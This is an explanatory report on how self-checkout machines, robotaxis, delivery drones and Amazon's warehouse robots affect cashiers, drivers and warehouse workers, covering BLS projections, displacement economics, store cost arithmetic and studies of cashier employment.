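# Robotaxis, drone delivery, self-checkout and warehouse robots: their effect on low-wage manual jobs

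## The jobs at stake and how job loss is measured

Robotaxis, delivery drones, self-checkout machines and warehouse robots do part of the work of taxi drivers, couriers, cashiers and warehouse hands. A robotaxi carries paying passengers with no human driver in the car. A delivery drone is a small pilotless aircraft that brings a parcel or a meal to a customer's home. At a self-checkout, customers scan and pay for their goods themselves while an employee watches over several machines. Warehouse robots carry shelves, sort parcels and, in some buildings, pick up single items. American supermarkets have had self-checkout since the 1990s, while Waymo opened its driverless taxi service in Phoenix to the general public only in 2020.

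Statisticians classify most of the jobs at stake as low-skill, meaning that they require no formal credential and only short training, though the work still takes ability. These jobs employ millions of people who have few better-paid alternatives, so economists want to know how many jobs the machines will eliminate, how fast, and what will happen to pay. These effects are hard to measure because a store can end up with fewer cashiers without laying anyone off, and a driver can lose much of their income while still driving every day.

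### The occupations

On August 27, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) released its *Employment Projections* (2026), which cover 2025 to 2035. The table shows these projections for each group of workers, along with their median pay and the machine that competes with them.

| Occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Projected jobs, 2035 | Change | Median annual pay, May 2025 | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
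| Cashiers | 3,106,300 | 2,905,700 | −6% | $32,880 | Self-checkout |
| Taxi drivers, including ride-hailing drivers | 204,200 | 227,700 | +12% | $42,100 (employees only) | Robotaxis |
| Hand laborers and material movers | 6,917,800 | 7,206,700 | +4% | $38,220 | Warehouse robots |
| Delivery drivers (light truck drivers and driver/sales workers) | 1,511,400 | 1,614,500 | +7% | $43,950 | Delivery drones |
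| Heavy truck drivers | 2,221,200 | 2,305,000 | +4% | $58,640 | Driverless trucks |

The first four rows add up to about 11.7 million jobs, or 7 percent of the 170.3 million in the country. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects them to grow by about 215,000 over the decade, a little under 2 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for all employment. It expects only cashier jobs to decline. In trucking, the last row, Aurora Innovation began running freight trucks between Dallas and Houston without a human driver in 2025, but payroll employment held at about 1.47 million from August to November 2026, according to BLS.

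The totals overstate how many jobs the machines could affect, especially in the third row. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hand Laborers and Material Movers* includes 419,500 vehicle cleaners and 156,400 refuse collectors in this group, and warehouse robots do neither job. Only 22 percent of the group, roughly 1.5 million people, work in transportation and warehousing, while 35 percent work in retail. Stockers and order fillers, who put goods on shelves and collect customers' orders, account for 250,700 of the 288,900 jobs the bureau expects the group to add, because it expects online orders to keep increasing. It expects the number of hand packers to fall by 5 percent, partly because grocery stores with self-checkout need fewer baggers, and the small number of machine feeders to fall by 13 percent.

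The table leaves out some affected jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 228,900 couriers and messengers as a separate occupation and projects 8 percent growth for them. It also counts 827,700 shipping, receiving and inventory clerks, many of whom work in the same warehouses as the order fillers. It projects a loss of 62,800 of these clerk jobs, far more than the loss it projects for packers.

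The cashiers' annual pay of $32,880 is the hourly median of $15.81 multiplied by 2,080 hours, a full-time year. But many cashiers work part time, and one who works twenty hours a week at that rate earns about $16,400.

### What the official projections assume

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment in six steps, moving from the whole economy to individual occupations: the labor force, the overall economy, final demand, output by industry, employment by industry and employment by occupation. BLS assumes full employment in the final year, so the size of the labor force more or less fixes the total number of jobs in 2035 before the model estimates how many cashiers or drivers there will be. If the model removes 200,000 cashier jobs, it places the same number of workers in other jobs. The projections can therefore show which occupations shrink relative to others, but not whether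 machines cause lasting unemployment.

The other large assumption is that productivity will rise at its historical pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adjusts for a new technology only where it finds "convincing evidence for a change". It considers the possibility that AI will speed up productivity growth, but does not change its projections. BLS reasons that if productivity grew faster by the same amount in every industry, output would be higher and employment the same. If it grew faster in some industries than in others, employment would shift between them, but BLS has no data to estimate those differences and declines to guess. It adds that its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than it has in the past. BLS had already written in its article on the previous projections, for 2024–34, that the methods "are not designed to account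 for rapid change".

Self-checkout has been spreading for three decades, so its effect on cashiers is already in the historical data that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses for its projections. The BLS's *Cashiers* attributes the projected fall in employment to self-checkout and online shopping, even though retail sales are expected to rise. Because the projection does not separate the two causes, the 6 percent decline is not an estimate of self-checkout's effect alone.

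The 12 percent growth projected for taxi drivers has no comparable support. Uber and Lyft grew over the past decade, while robotaxis operated in too few cities through 2025 to affect the national count of drivers much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs* attributes much of the projected growth to greater demand for ride-hailing drivers and does not mention driverless cars. The projection therefore assumes that the past decade's pattern will continue, so it is not evidence that robotaxis will not displace drivers.

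The bureau's caution is still defensible. BLS points out that occupations combine many tasks, that employers take time to work out how to use a new machine, and that displacement has usually taken longer than technologists expected. Earlier forecasts of automation often failed because forecasters considered what machines could do but neglected what they cost and how fast firms bought them. A statistical agency that had adjusted its projections for every promising prototype would have a poor record. But this caution makes the projections only a rough baseline. In the 2024–34 round, BLS projected a loss of 181,900 jobs in retail trade; one year later, it projected a loss of 27,500. The revision is more than five times as large as the newer projected loss. BLS advises readers to give more weight to the direction and relative size of the changes than to the exact values.

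### Why the counts of drivers disagree

The table lists 204,200 taxi drivers, while counts of everyone who earns something from ride-hailing over a year exceed a million. Both can be right, because the BLS figure is the number of jobs at a typical moment, while the larger figures include everyone who drove at any time in the year. If 1.2 million people drive during a year, for an average of two months each, then about 200,000 are driving at any one moment. The two figures in this example differ because of turnover, the share of a job's workers who leave it in a year for any reason, which is high in ride-hailing.

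Side work widens the gap, because many people drive for a few hours a week on top of another job, and government surveys that ask households about their work in a particular week sometimes miss it. Payroll records don't solve the problem because they leave out self-employed people. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 86 percent of taxi drivers are self-employed, a category that includes independent contractors. Most ride-hailing drivers are contractors.

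The pay column is misleading for the same reason. The bureau's wage survey leaves out the self-employed, so the median of $42,100 describes only the remaining 14 percent, fewer than 30,000 people, most of whom work for taxi and limousine companies. It is not a reliable guide to what an Uber driver earns. Ride-hailing drivers also usually pay for their own fuel and maintenance, so any figure for their earnings needs to be labeled as before or after those costs.

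The count of a million or more is the better guide to how many people would notice if fares disappeared. But it greatly exaggerates the number of livelihoods at stake, because someone who drove on three weekends in May counts the same as someone who drives sixty hours a week. Total hours driven would be a better measure of livelihoods, but the platforms rarely publish their figures in full.

Food couriers are also hard to count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Delivery Truck Drivers and Driver/Sales Workers* classifies people who deliver takeout in their own cars, including those who find work through an app, as driver/sales workers. In 2024 only 7 percent of that occupation, about 32,000 people, were self-employed. That can only be a small part of the people who deliver for an app at some point in a year.

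### From tasks to jobs

Economists who study automation mostly start from tasks, the individual activities that make up a job, such as scanning goods. Machines usually take over tasks before they take over whole jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists cashiers' duties that include greeting customers, scanning purchases, taking payment, bagging, handling returns, answering questions and counting the money in the register. Self-checkout moves scanning, paying and bagging to the customer. A worker still has to handle returns, check the age of anyone buying beer, and oversee the machines, a task that did not exist before self-checkout.

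Driving, by contrast, is nearly all of a taxi driver's job. Drivers also clean the car, check it for problems, load luggage and operate wheelchair lifts, and a robotaxi company has to pay somebody for at least the cleaning and the checks. BLS would probably count the person who washes the car as a vehicle cleaner (third row of the table), so some of the work would move to a lower-paid occupation, with median pay of $35,830.

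Displacement is the fall in demand for workers to do a task when a machine or the customer does it instead, whether or not anyone is laid off. Two forces work against it. One is the productivity effect: if the machine lowers costs and the firm cuts its prices, sales rise and the firm needs more labor for the remaining tasks. The machine may also create new tasks, such as repairing robots. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, the economists most closely associated with this framework, treat the net effect on labor demand as the balance of displacement and these two forces, so there is no general rule for whether automation adds or removes jobs.

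A small example with invented numbers makes the sizes clearer. A warehouse employs 100 people and ships 100,000 parcels a day. Robots halve the labor needed per parcel. At unchanged volume the warehouse needs 50 people, so displacement is 50 jobs. Now let lower prices raise sales by 20 percent. The warehouse ships 120,000 parcels and needs 60 people. The productivity effect has brought back 10 jobs, and if the robots need 5 technicians, employment settles at 65. In general, leaving new tasks aside,

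workers after = workers before × (1 − s) × (1 + g),

where s is the share of labor saved per unit and g is the growth in sales. For employment to hold steady, g must equal s / (1 − s). A machine that saves 10 percent of labor needs sales to grow by only 11 percent. A machine that saves half needs them to double, which is a lot to ask of a supermarket, since people do not buy twice the groceries because the checkout got cheaper. Taxi rides may respond more strongly to price.

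The 20 percent rise in sales depends on the robots costing much less than the labor they replace. Suppose wages made up 40 percent of the cost of a parcel, so that halving labor saves 20 percent of the old cost. If the robots cost 4 percent of the old cost, the total falls by 16 percent, and a price cut of that size could plausibly raise sales by a fifth. If the robots cost 18 percent, the firm still buys them, because it saves 2 percent. But prices then fall by 2 percent at most, sales rise by perhaps 2.5 percent, and the warehouse employs 51 people instead of 60. The robots displace the same number of workers in both cases, but in the second, higher sales offset almost none of the loss.

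Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technology" for automation that replaces workers but raises productivity little. It can be worse for workers than automation that raises productivity a lot. A highly productive machine displaces people, but it also makes the service much cheaper, which creates demand for labor in the same firm or, as customers spend what they save, elsewhere. A so-so machine that is just cheap enough to buy displaces people without creating much of that demand. Self-checkout is a plausible example because customers do a good part of the work themselves, unpaid. New jobs elsewhere do not guarantee work for the person displaced, since they may be in another town or need a license the former cashier does not hold.

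### Layoffs, avoided hiring, hours and hourly earnings

Displacement can take the form of layoffs, jobs that never open, fewer hours, or lower hourly pay. Each shows up differently in the data, and a report of "no job losses" often means only that nobody found layoffs.

Layoffs are the easiest job losses to see. The BLS's monthly survey of employers, the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, counts layoffs and discharges by industry. American employers with at least 100 workers must also generally give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. These sources suit losses like those of the China shock, when US manufacturing lost a million or more jobs as imports from China grew between the 1990s and about 2011. They are poorly suited to service work, because a supermarket that cuts six cashiers files no notice and the monthly survey does not record why an employer let someone go.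 Neither source covers contractors, since a ride-hailing company that sends a driver fewer passengers has not dismissed anyone.

Avoided hiring occurs when an employer does not create or refill a job that it would have without the machine. In high-turnover work, this is the obvious way to cut staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 521,300 openings for cashiers each year, all to replace people who move to other occupations or leave the labor force. The projected decline averages 20,000 jobs a year. Employers could bring about the entire decline by leaving roughly one in twenty-five vacancies unfilled, without laying off any current cashiers. These openings exclude those created when cashiers move from one store to another, so an individual store has even more vacancies it could leave unfilled. The loss falls on people who would otherwise have been hired, and they do not know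 that they are the ones affected.

No survey counts the workers an employer would have hired without the machine, so researchers have to estimate the number. A fall in hiring while layoffs hold steady is a hint, and so is a drop in workers per parcel or per dollar of sales. Difference-in-differences provides better evidence. It compares the change over time in an affected group, such as stores that installed self-checkout, with the change in stores that did not. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and it is unreliable when the machine affects the comparison group too, as when drivers leave a city with robotaxis and compete for passengers in the next one. Company plans are another source and give explicit figures, but a firm that expects to ship 60 percent more parcels with 10 percent more people has not necessarily avoided hiring the difference,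 because without the robots its prices might have been higher and its sales lower.

Cuts in hours fall between these cases. The worker keeps the job but earns less each week, and the employment count does not change. BLS publishes average weekly hours by industry from its payroll survey, and its household survey counts people who work part-time but want full-time work. Neither survey is detailed enough to isolate changes in hours in a grocery store's checkout area, which requires the chain's own work schedules.

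Ride-hailing drivers are most likely to lose work in the form of lower hourly earnings, and the official wage survey misses this loss because it excludes the self-employed. Trip data from platforms or city regulators show fares, trips and waiting time, while tax returns show income after expenses but not hours. Waiting time is the most important of these measures because it rises when drivers have fewer passengers. If robotaxis take a tenth of the passengers and every driver stays on the road, each driver carries a tenth fewer people per hour and, at unchanged fares, takes in about a tenth less. If a tenth of the drivers quit instead, those who remain earn what they earned before. The same displacement can therefore appear in the data as lower pay or as fewer drivers.

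## Self-checkout and supermarket cashiers

Kroger, an American supermarket chain, installed the first self-checkout machines in its Atlanta stores in 1986, according to *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (Eom and Schneider, 2024). Other large retailers waited until the 1990s to try them. The share of American supermarkets with self-checkout rose from 6 percent in 1999 to 38 percent in 2003, according to *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025), and self-checkout has since reached 96 percent of grocery stores.

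Counting the stores that have self-checkout overstates the change, because a store can have the machines and still serve most customers at cashier lanes. FMI, the trade association of American food retailers and their suppliers, tracks the share of transactions that go through self-checkout. That share was 18 percent in 2018 and about 30 percent in 2021, according to Leaders' *Self-Checkout the Answer to Worker Shortage*. Markenson (2026) reports in *Stats and Facts from FMI's Signature Operations Benchmarking Report* that the latest figure is one-third, with about 60 percent of transactions still going through cashier lanes. The share therefore grew by about 12 percentage points in three years, two of them pandemic years, but has grown by only about 3 points since.

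Self-checkout use could still rise a good deal. For a 2026 study summarized by the University of Leicester, criminologist Matt Hopkins collected data from 39 large retailers in Europe, North America and elsewhere. In their stores with self-checkout, 54 percent of transactions go through the machines. The machines' share of sales is lower, since people with a full cart tend to choose a cashier.

### How the work is divided

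A self-checkout machine adds up the bill and takes the payment. Many models also weigh the bagging area to check that the customer has scanned what they put there. The customer does the rest of the cashier's work: finding barcodes, looking up the code for loose tomatoes, and bagging. Moradi and colleagues call self-checkout "pseudo-automation" because it shifts most of the work to unpaid customers instead of automating it. Grocers had shifted work to customers before. Until Piggly Wiggly opened its first store in 1916, shoppers usually handed a list to a clerk, who fetched and measured the goods.

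Employees still handle the tasks that customers can't do or can't be trusted to do. They approve alcohol sales, cancel items scanned by mistake, refill the receipt paper and watch for theft. Andrews's *The End of the (Checkout) Line?* cites a 2006 industry study in which customers needed help one time in three. A manager also told Andrews that her store had about one machine out of order every day.

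Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 current and former American cashiers, each with at least a year's experience of self-checkout. The cashiers said they had to help several customers at once and spent more of their time dealing with problems and policing customers. Those who still worked at ordinary registers said that work had become harder too, because customers with small, easy purchases now used the machines. Several cashiers told customers the machine was at fault, to avoid seeming to accuse them of stealing. Ten of the interviewees came from a workers' rights group and an online forum for retail complaints, which could have skewed the sample, so the researchers recruited the other twelve through a Facebook advertisement aimed at people who listed cashiering or similar retail work as their occupation. The two groups gave similar accounts.

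In a larger survey, ECR Retail Loss, a research group that works with retailers, asked more than 6,000 workers in America, Australia and Europe about supervising self-checkout machines. Retail Technology Innovation Hub (2022) reports in *ECR Retail Loss report offers insights into realities of managing self-checkout* that 59 percent usually did this alone. The largest group, 38 percent, looked after seven or more machines, while 84 percent of respondents thought one person should have six at most.

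Some supermarkets in Singapore, Japan and China have divided the job differently, with better results for cashiers. In their "scan-only" format, the cashier scans and packs, and the customer pays at a separate machine. *Automation Enables Specialization* (Gong and Png, 2023) tested the format at four Singapore stores that temporarily had both kinds of counter. Managers rotated cashiers between the two each day, so the researchers could compare each cashier's performance at both. Across 38 cashiers and 152,246 transactions, cashiers scanned about 11 percent faster when they did not have to take payment (95 percent confidence interval roughly 5 to 17 percent). Each open counter served about 21 percent more customers per hour. At that rate, a store could serve the same number of customers with about 17 percent fewer cashier hours at the counter, so this format can displace workers too.

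The cashiers liked the scan-only job, though. *Redesigning Jobs by Automating Disfavored Tasks Benefits Workers* found, in survey experiments at a supermarket chain that was converting its stores, that they valued it at between 1.5 and 7.3 percent of their wages. It also found that their heart rates were 3.5 percent lower at the new counters. Ong and Png (2021), in *Automation, Deskilling, and Labor Supply*, put the value at 4.1 percent of wages, which would be about 65 cents an hour for the median American cashier. These findings don't apply to American self-checkout, because the Singapore machine took over handling cash, which cashiers found stressful, while the American one takes over routine sales and leaves staff with the disputes.

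### What a store saves

Whether self-checkout pays for itself depends mainly on how many staffed lanes it replaces. The example here is a supermarket with $20 million in annual sales that is open 100 hours a week and installs six machines. The sales and hours are assumptions, and most of the other numbers come from published figures.

- **Machines.** Leaders gives an installed price of $14,000 to $40,000 each. At the midpoint, six cost $162,000, or $27,000 a year if they last six years. Allowing another $13,000 for upkeep, a guess, brings the total to $40,000 a year.
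- **Labor.** The median cashier earns $15.81 an hour. With a fifth added for payroll taxes and benefits, one position staffed for all 5,200 opening hours costs about $98,800 a year. The six machines need one attendant, which fits the usual practice of one or two workers for every five to ten machines.
- **Theft and mistakes.** Adrian Beck, also of Leicester, found that a typical retailer's losses rise by 0.01 percent of total sales for each 1 percent of sales that goes through self-checkout, as Fuels Market News describes in *New Report Reveals the Extent of Losses from Self-Checkout*. If a quarter of this store's sales go through the machines, it loses an extra $50,000 a year.

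The machines, the losses and the attendant together cost $188,800, as much as 1.9 staffed lanes. The store therefore breaks even if the machines let it have about two fewer cashiers at the registers, on average, throughout its opening hours. If they replace three cashiers, it gains $107,600.

The loss figure is the most disputed part of the calculation. The Conversation cites a British study of a million transactions in which stores lost 3.97 percent of stock with self-service systems and 1.47 percent without them. A 2.5-point gap on $5 million of self-checkout sales would cost this store $125,000. The table shows what the store would gain or lose each year under both estimates.

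| Staffed lanes replaced | Extra losses of $50,000 | Extra losses of $125,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +$8,800 | −$66,200 |
| 3 | +$107,600 | +$32,600 |
| 4 | +$206,400 | +$131,400 |

The lower estimate is more plausible for a large grocer today. Hopkins found that losses rose by 22 percent on average in the first year after a store introduced self-checkout, and that stores with the machines lost 33 percent more than comparable stores without them, according to Kiosk Marketplace's *Self-checkout's shrink problem persists, report says* (2026). Grocers typically already lose about 0.67 percent of sales, so those increases would cost the example store about $29,000 and $44,000. Some higher figures come from companies with a commercial interest. Grabango, which makes a competing checkout technology, puts losses at self-checkout at 3.5 percent of sales, sixteen times the rate at cashier lanes, according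 to CSP Daily News.

In the three-lane case, the store needs two fewer people on duty at any moment, or 10,400 fewer hours a year. That is five full-time jobs, or ten at twenty hours a week. The gain of $107,600 is about half a percent of sales, but it would raise the store's profit by a quarter. At the 2.1 percent profit margin that Markenson reports for food retailers in 2025, the store would otherwise make about $420,000. A second attendant would eliminate nearly all of the gain.

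### What has happened to cashier jobs

Andrews's research shows how a chain can save money by staffing fewer lanes without laying anyone off. He interviewed fifteen managers at seven stores of a unionized chain in the northeastern United States, and the president of the union local. The union contract barred the company from taking anyone off the payroll because of a new checkout system. Managers had instructions not to cut hours when the machines arrived and to save as people left. One explained that when a cashier with twenty hours a week quit, the store could drop those hours while a colleague kept his thirty-five, and said that this "didn't hurt anybody". However, the person the store would otherwise have hired missed out on a job.

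Other managers told Andrews that self-checkout had changed nothing. One had scheduled at least as many hours as before, and another would have hired twenty cashiers the next day if he could have found them. Both accounts are believable. In a store that cannot fill its vacancies, the machines at first do work nobody was available to do. They displace workers later, if applicants return and the store no longer has jobs for them. The chain also limited self-checkout to about 17 or 18 percent of sales because it thought customers valued the cashiers.

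Andrews also looked at national grocery store employment through 2010 and saw no lasting decline after self-checkout arrived. In 2022 he still thought the machines had not eliminated jobs as people had feared, and the journalist Sydney Pereira noted that the number of cashiers had grown since 2010. That growth is weak evidence, because the number might have grown more without self-checkout. Starting from 2010 also makes the growth look larger, since employers had just cut millions of jobs in a recession.

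Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *From Human Cashiers to Machine*, used difference-in-differences on daily records from a Korean office-supply chain. Three of its stores adopted self-checkout at different dates in 2022 and 2023, and seventeen did not. Relative to the other stores, transactions at staffed counters in the adopting stores fell by about 16 percent, while the number of cashiers working those counters fell by about 4 percent. The average purchase at the counter grew by 7 percent, which suggests that customers with small purchases had moved to the machines.

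That is the closest thing to a causal estimate, but it is weak evidence. Only three stores adopted self-checkout, so a local event at one of them, such as a new competitor opening, could produce a 4 percent change. The stores averaged 2.6 cashiers a day, so the fall amounts to about a tenth of a cashier per store. The fall disappeared when Kim and colleagues compared each adopting store with only its closest match, but it was about 3 percent when they used two or more matches. They also describe the result inconsistently, reporting a significant fall in cashiers in one part of the paper and stable staffing in another. Their measure counts people who rang up a sale at a staffed counter on a given day, so it misses cuts in hours and would count an employee who moved from the counter to supervising the machines as a lost cashier.

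American evidence of this kind is even thinner. *Is the Cashier Industry Checked Out?*, an undergraduate thesis (Sheil, 2025), compared states and found fewer cashiers where self-checkout had grown more, but the relationship was not statistically significant. State totals are probably too coarse to show an effect of a few percent. There seems to be no convincing causal estimate, for any country, of how many cashier jobs self-checkout has eliminated. Given the cost arithmetic and Andrews's interviews, self-checkout has very likely led stores to hire fewer cashiers than they otherwise would have, but how many fewer is unknown.

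There is better evidence that many stores with self-checkout are short of staff. Eom and Schneider used the Shift Project, a survey of hourly workers at large American retail and food chains. Among 14,778 respondents, 29 percent of those in workplaces with self-checkout said there were always too few people to get the work done, compared with 23 percent in workplaces without it. Including those who answered "often", the figures were 61 and 52 percent. If the machines did all the work of the missing cashiers, the two groups should give similar answers, so the gap suggests that some employers cut more staff than the machines could replace.

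But understaffing could also lead to self-checkout, since a store that can't find cashiers has more reason to buy machines. Eom and Schneider adjusted for workers' age, education, pay, union coverage and scheduling, among other things, but they do not list employer as one of the adjustments. Understaffing varies widely between chains, with 3 percent of workers at Trader Joe's reporting that it was constant, compared with 47 percent at CVS. If chains with thin staffing are also more likely to use self-checkout, part of the gap reflects differences between chains. The same caution applies to the findings that workers in places with self-checkout were 14 percent more likely to say that customers rarely or never respected them, and 12 percent more likely to say that customers often or always bullied them.

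Workers often describe the effect of self-checkout as a loss of hours. In an interview for a New America project, recounted in Brookings's *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self-checkout*, a cashier at a store with eight machines said the company used them to cut both hours and staff. Retail workers who lose hours can also fall below the threshold for health insurance.

### Self-checkout or online shopping?

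The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes its projected decline in cashier jobs to both self-checkout and online shopping. For the same number of lost cashier hours, self-checkout leaves less paid work in the store. When a shopper orders groceries for pickup, the store doesn't need a cashier for the sale, but it does need someone to collect the goods and bring them out. At a self-checkout, the shopper does the cashier's work, and the only new job is the attendant's.

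In the past few years, online shopping has probably grown faster than self-checkout as a cause of reduced demand for cashiers. The self-checkout share of grocery transactions has barely changed since 2021, while e-commerce now accounts for nearly three-quarters of the growth in grocery spending, according to a study by FMI and the research firm NielsenIQ (FMI, 2026). In a separate FMI survey, 80 percent of food retailers offered online shopping and 67 percent offered curbside pickup. Before 2021, self-checkout may well have been the faster-growing cause, as its share rose 12 percentage points in three years.

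This is only a rough inference, because spending is a poor measure of cashier work. A $200 online order replaces one long transaction, while a $10 lunch bought at self-checkout replaces a short one. Many cashiers also work outside grocery stores. To separate the two causes properly, a researcher would need to know when each store installed its machines, how its online orders grew, and how many hours its cashiers and order fillers worked.

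### Is it a so-so technology?

Acemoglu and Restrepo use self-checkout as an example of so-so technology. Brookings quotes an MIT task force that took a similar view, reasoning that the machines must raise productivity somewhat, or stores would have kept their cashiers, but that they displace a lot of labor for a small gain.

The store in the cost example fits this description. If it passed its whole gain of $107,600 on to customers, a $100 grocery bill would fall by 54 cents. If the store employs the equivalent of 100 full-time workers and self-checkout removes five of those jobs, sales would have to grow by about 5 percent to bring them back, and a price cut of half a percent won't do that. Customers would create some work elsewhere by spending their savings, but $107,600 pays for fewer than five jobs. The result depends on how many lanes the machines replace and how much customers steal.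 A store that replaces four lanes and loses little to theft gains twice as much.

In IZA World of Labor's *Self-checkout and Neo-Luddism* (2019), the labor economist Daniel Hamermesh argues for welcoming self-checkout machines. He says that because retail is highly competitive, lower costs lead to lower prices and higher sales, which offset part of the job loss. Making and servicing the machines also employs other workers. His main argument is that customers save time. Customers took longer per item than cashiers in research he cites by Lester Lusher, Geoffrey Schnorr and Rebecca Taylor, but he expects shorter lines to more than make up for this. A minute saved on each of many millions of shopping trips is worth a lot in total, even if shoppers barely notice it. He compares the machines to barcodes, which meant stores no longer had to stamp a price on every can, and he favors retraining the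 few workers who lose their jobs.

Hamermesh's point about time exposes a gap in the so-so argument, because a store's accounts leave out both the minutes customers save in line and the minutes they spend scanning. Customers could gain a lot from a machine that barely changes the store's costs. He adds that if self-checkout saved no time overall, people would stop using it and it would disappear. But continued use is an imperfect sign that it saves time. A store can close staffed lanes until the machines are the quicker choice, even if everyone waited less before, and shoppers may misjudge the time. Soon after the first trials, a Kroger vice president said that self-checkout took customers longer but felt faster because they were busy scanning, according to TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026).

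Even if Hamermesh is right about time, he is addressing whether society gains, while Acemoglu and Restrepo are addressing demand for labor. Self-checkout could be good for shoppers and still be bad for people looking for cashier jobs. His comparison with barcodes supports Acemoglu and Restrepo's side, since barcodes eliminated a tedious task and self-checkout mostly shifts one to the customer.

### Retreats, staffing rules and cashierless stores

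Some large retailers have cut back on self-checkout. Dollar General, a discount chain, removed it from 12,000 stores in 2024, and Target limited its machines to customers with ten items or fewer around the same time, according to TechSpot. Walmart took the machines out of a handful of stores, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Self-Checkout Solutions Offer Convenience and Efficiency*. Walmart, Costco and Kroger have also assigned more employees to watch the machines they kept. In a 2026 survey of 340 retail operators, 36 percent planned to invest in self-checkout that year, down from 43 percent the year before.

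The cost example helps explain why the retreat has been uneven. A small discount store may have only one or two people at the registers, so it cannot replace two lanes and still have an attendant. Even modest theft then makes the machines a bad investment. A busy supermarket can replace three or four lanes and has good reason to keep the machines. Target's limit reserves them for small purchases that customers scan quickly and sends full carts to cashiers. The national share of transactions at self-checkout has not fallen, so these decisions look more like adjustments than the end of the technology. They bring back some cashier hours at the affected stores, but none of these chains has published how many.

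Retailers have also become better at limiting losses. Losses jump when a store first installs self-checkout, but total losses across the retailers Hopkins studied are no higher than in 2018, according to Convenience Store (2026). Missed scans, the most common problem, occur in 1 to 4.8 percent of self-checkout transactions and cost €2.50 each on average. When the screen asks customers to check an item, more than 80 percent correct the mistake. Customers who leave without paying at all are far rarer but cost €88 each time, and exit gates reduced such cases by 28 percent at one retailer. Both measures make self-checkout more profitable, which weakens the case for bringing cashiers back.

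Unions have asked lawmakers to limit self-checkout machines or require more staff. In 2019 a union-backed ballot proposal in Oregon would have allowed only two machines per store. Hamermesh thought this amounted to a ban, because installing and servicing so few is uneconomical. California's state senate passed a bill in 2024 to limit how many machines one employee could supervise, but it did not become law. In 2025 Long Beach, California, adopted a rule requiring food and drug stores to have at least one employee for every three machines.

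Under the Long Beach ratio, the store with six machines would need a second attendant, at $98,800 a year. If the machines replace three lanes, the yearly gain falls from $107,600 to $8,800. The rule adds 5,200 hours of paid work if the store keeps all six machines, but the store could also remove three of them, or close self-checkout and reopen staffed lanes. The effect on jobs depends on which it chooses. The rule would also put the number of machines per attendant well below the limit of six that most workers in the ECR survey favored.

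Cashierless stores would go further than self-checkout, because nobody scans anything. Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to follow shoppers, record what they pick up and charge them as they leave. Amazon opened full grocery stores with the system in 2022 and removed it from them two years later. Moradi and colleagues recount a report in *The Information*, a technology news site, that about 1,000 workers in India had to review roughly 70 percent of the system's transactions in 2022. Amazon disputed this and said the workers were labeling data to train the system. If the report was right, much of the checkout work had moved to India. Cashierless stores still need people to stock shelves and answer questions.

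Simpler systems have lasted longer. At Uniqlo, a clothing chain, the checkout reads radio tags on the garments, so customers don't have to scan anything. This is closer to real automation than a supermarket self-checkout machine. Supermarkets now also use cameras to catch mistakes at existing checkouts. Netto, a German discount chain, won an industry award in 2026 for doing this with software from the company Trigo, according to Grocery Gazette's *The loss prevention data retailers need*. In Hopkins's study, technology that detects missed scans reduced losses by 9 percent, which is too little for stores to do without the attendant.

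## Amazon's warehouse robots and the workers it expects not to hire

Online shopping takes work away from cashiers but creates work in warehouses, where people store, pick and pack what customers order. Amazon employs almost 1.2 million people in the United States, more than three times as many as in 2018, which makes it the country's second-largest employer. In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's automation team expected robots to let the company avoid hiring more than 600,000 people by 2033. Whether this forecast is realistic depends largely on robots learning to handle individual products about as well as people do.

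### From the receiving dock to the truck

Amazon made its first big investment in robots in 2012, when it paid $775 million for the manufacturer Kiva Systems. Until then, its warehouse workers walked miles of aisles to find goods. A Kiva robot, which looks like a large hockey puck, drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a worker who stays in one place. Hercules, a later version, finds its way by reading markers on the floor.

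In a typical warehouse with these robots, new stock arrives at a workstation in plastic totes. A worker, whose job Amazon calls stowing, puts each item into a fabric "pod", a shelf unit about eight feet tall with compartments about a foot square. When a customer places an order, a robot brings the right pod to another worker, the picker, who finds the item and sends it on for packing. Some newer buildings also use Sequoia, a storage system that brings containers of goods to the picker at a height between mid-thigh and mid-chest. There, a robotic arm called Sparrow moves single items from one container to another.

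People still pack many orders, though some warehouses have machines that measure an order and seal it in a paper bag made to fit. Amazon's guide to its machines describes robots doing most of the work that follows. An arm called Robin lifts parcels off a conveyor and places them on small mobile robots, which carry them to be sorted. Another arm, Cardinal, reads the labels on parcels of up to 50 pounds and puts them into carts. A mobile robot called Proteus then takes the carts to the loading dock. At a warehouse near Nashville that Fortune (2024) visited, people loaded the orders onto the truck.

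The robots therefore do most of the carrying, while people do most of the work that requires hands. Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, said in October 2026 that the company had more than a million robots but only a few thousand arms that can grasp a product or parcel, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). This makes the number of robots a poor guide to how many pickers and stowers they have displaced. Amazon's statement that robots play a role in 75 percent of customer orders is also a poor guide, because it includes every order for which a robot brought the shelf and a person did the rest.

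### Why picking was hard, and what Vulcan changed

A parcel is fairly easy for a robot to handle because it has a label and usually a flat side that a suction cup can hold. The goods inside the pods are much harder to handle. One warehouse can hold more than a million different products, and a single compartment may contain a book, a bottle and a soft toy in a plastic bag, packed tightly behind elastic bands. Park, Kulick and colleagues point out in *Vulcan Pick* that gravity makes this worse, because a robot pulling an item sideways off a shelf can drag neighboring items onto the floor, whereas the other items in a box stay in place when one is lifted straight up.

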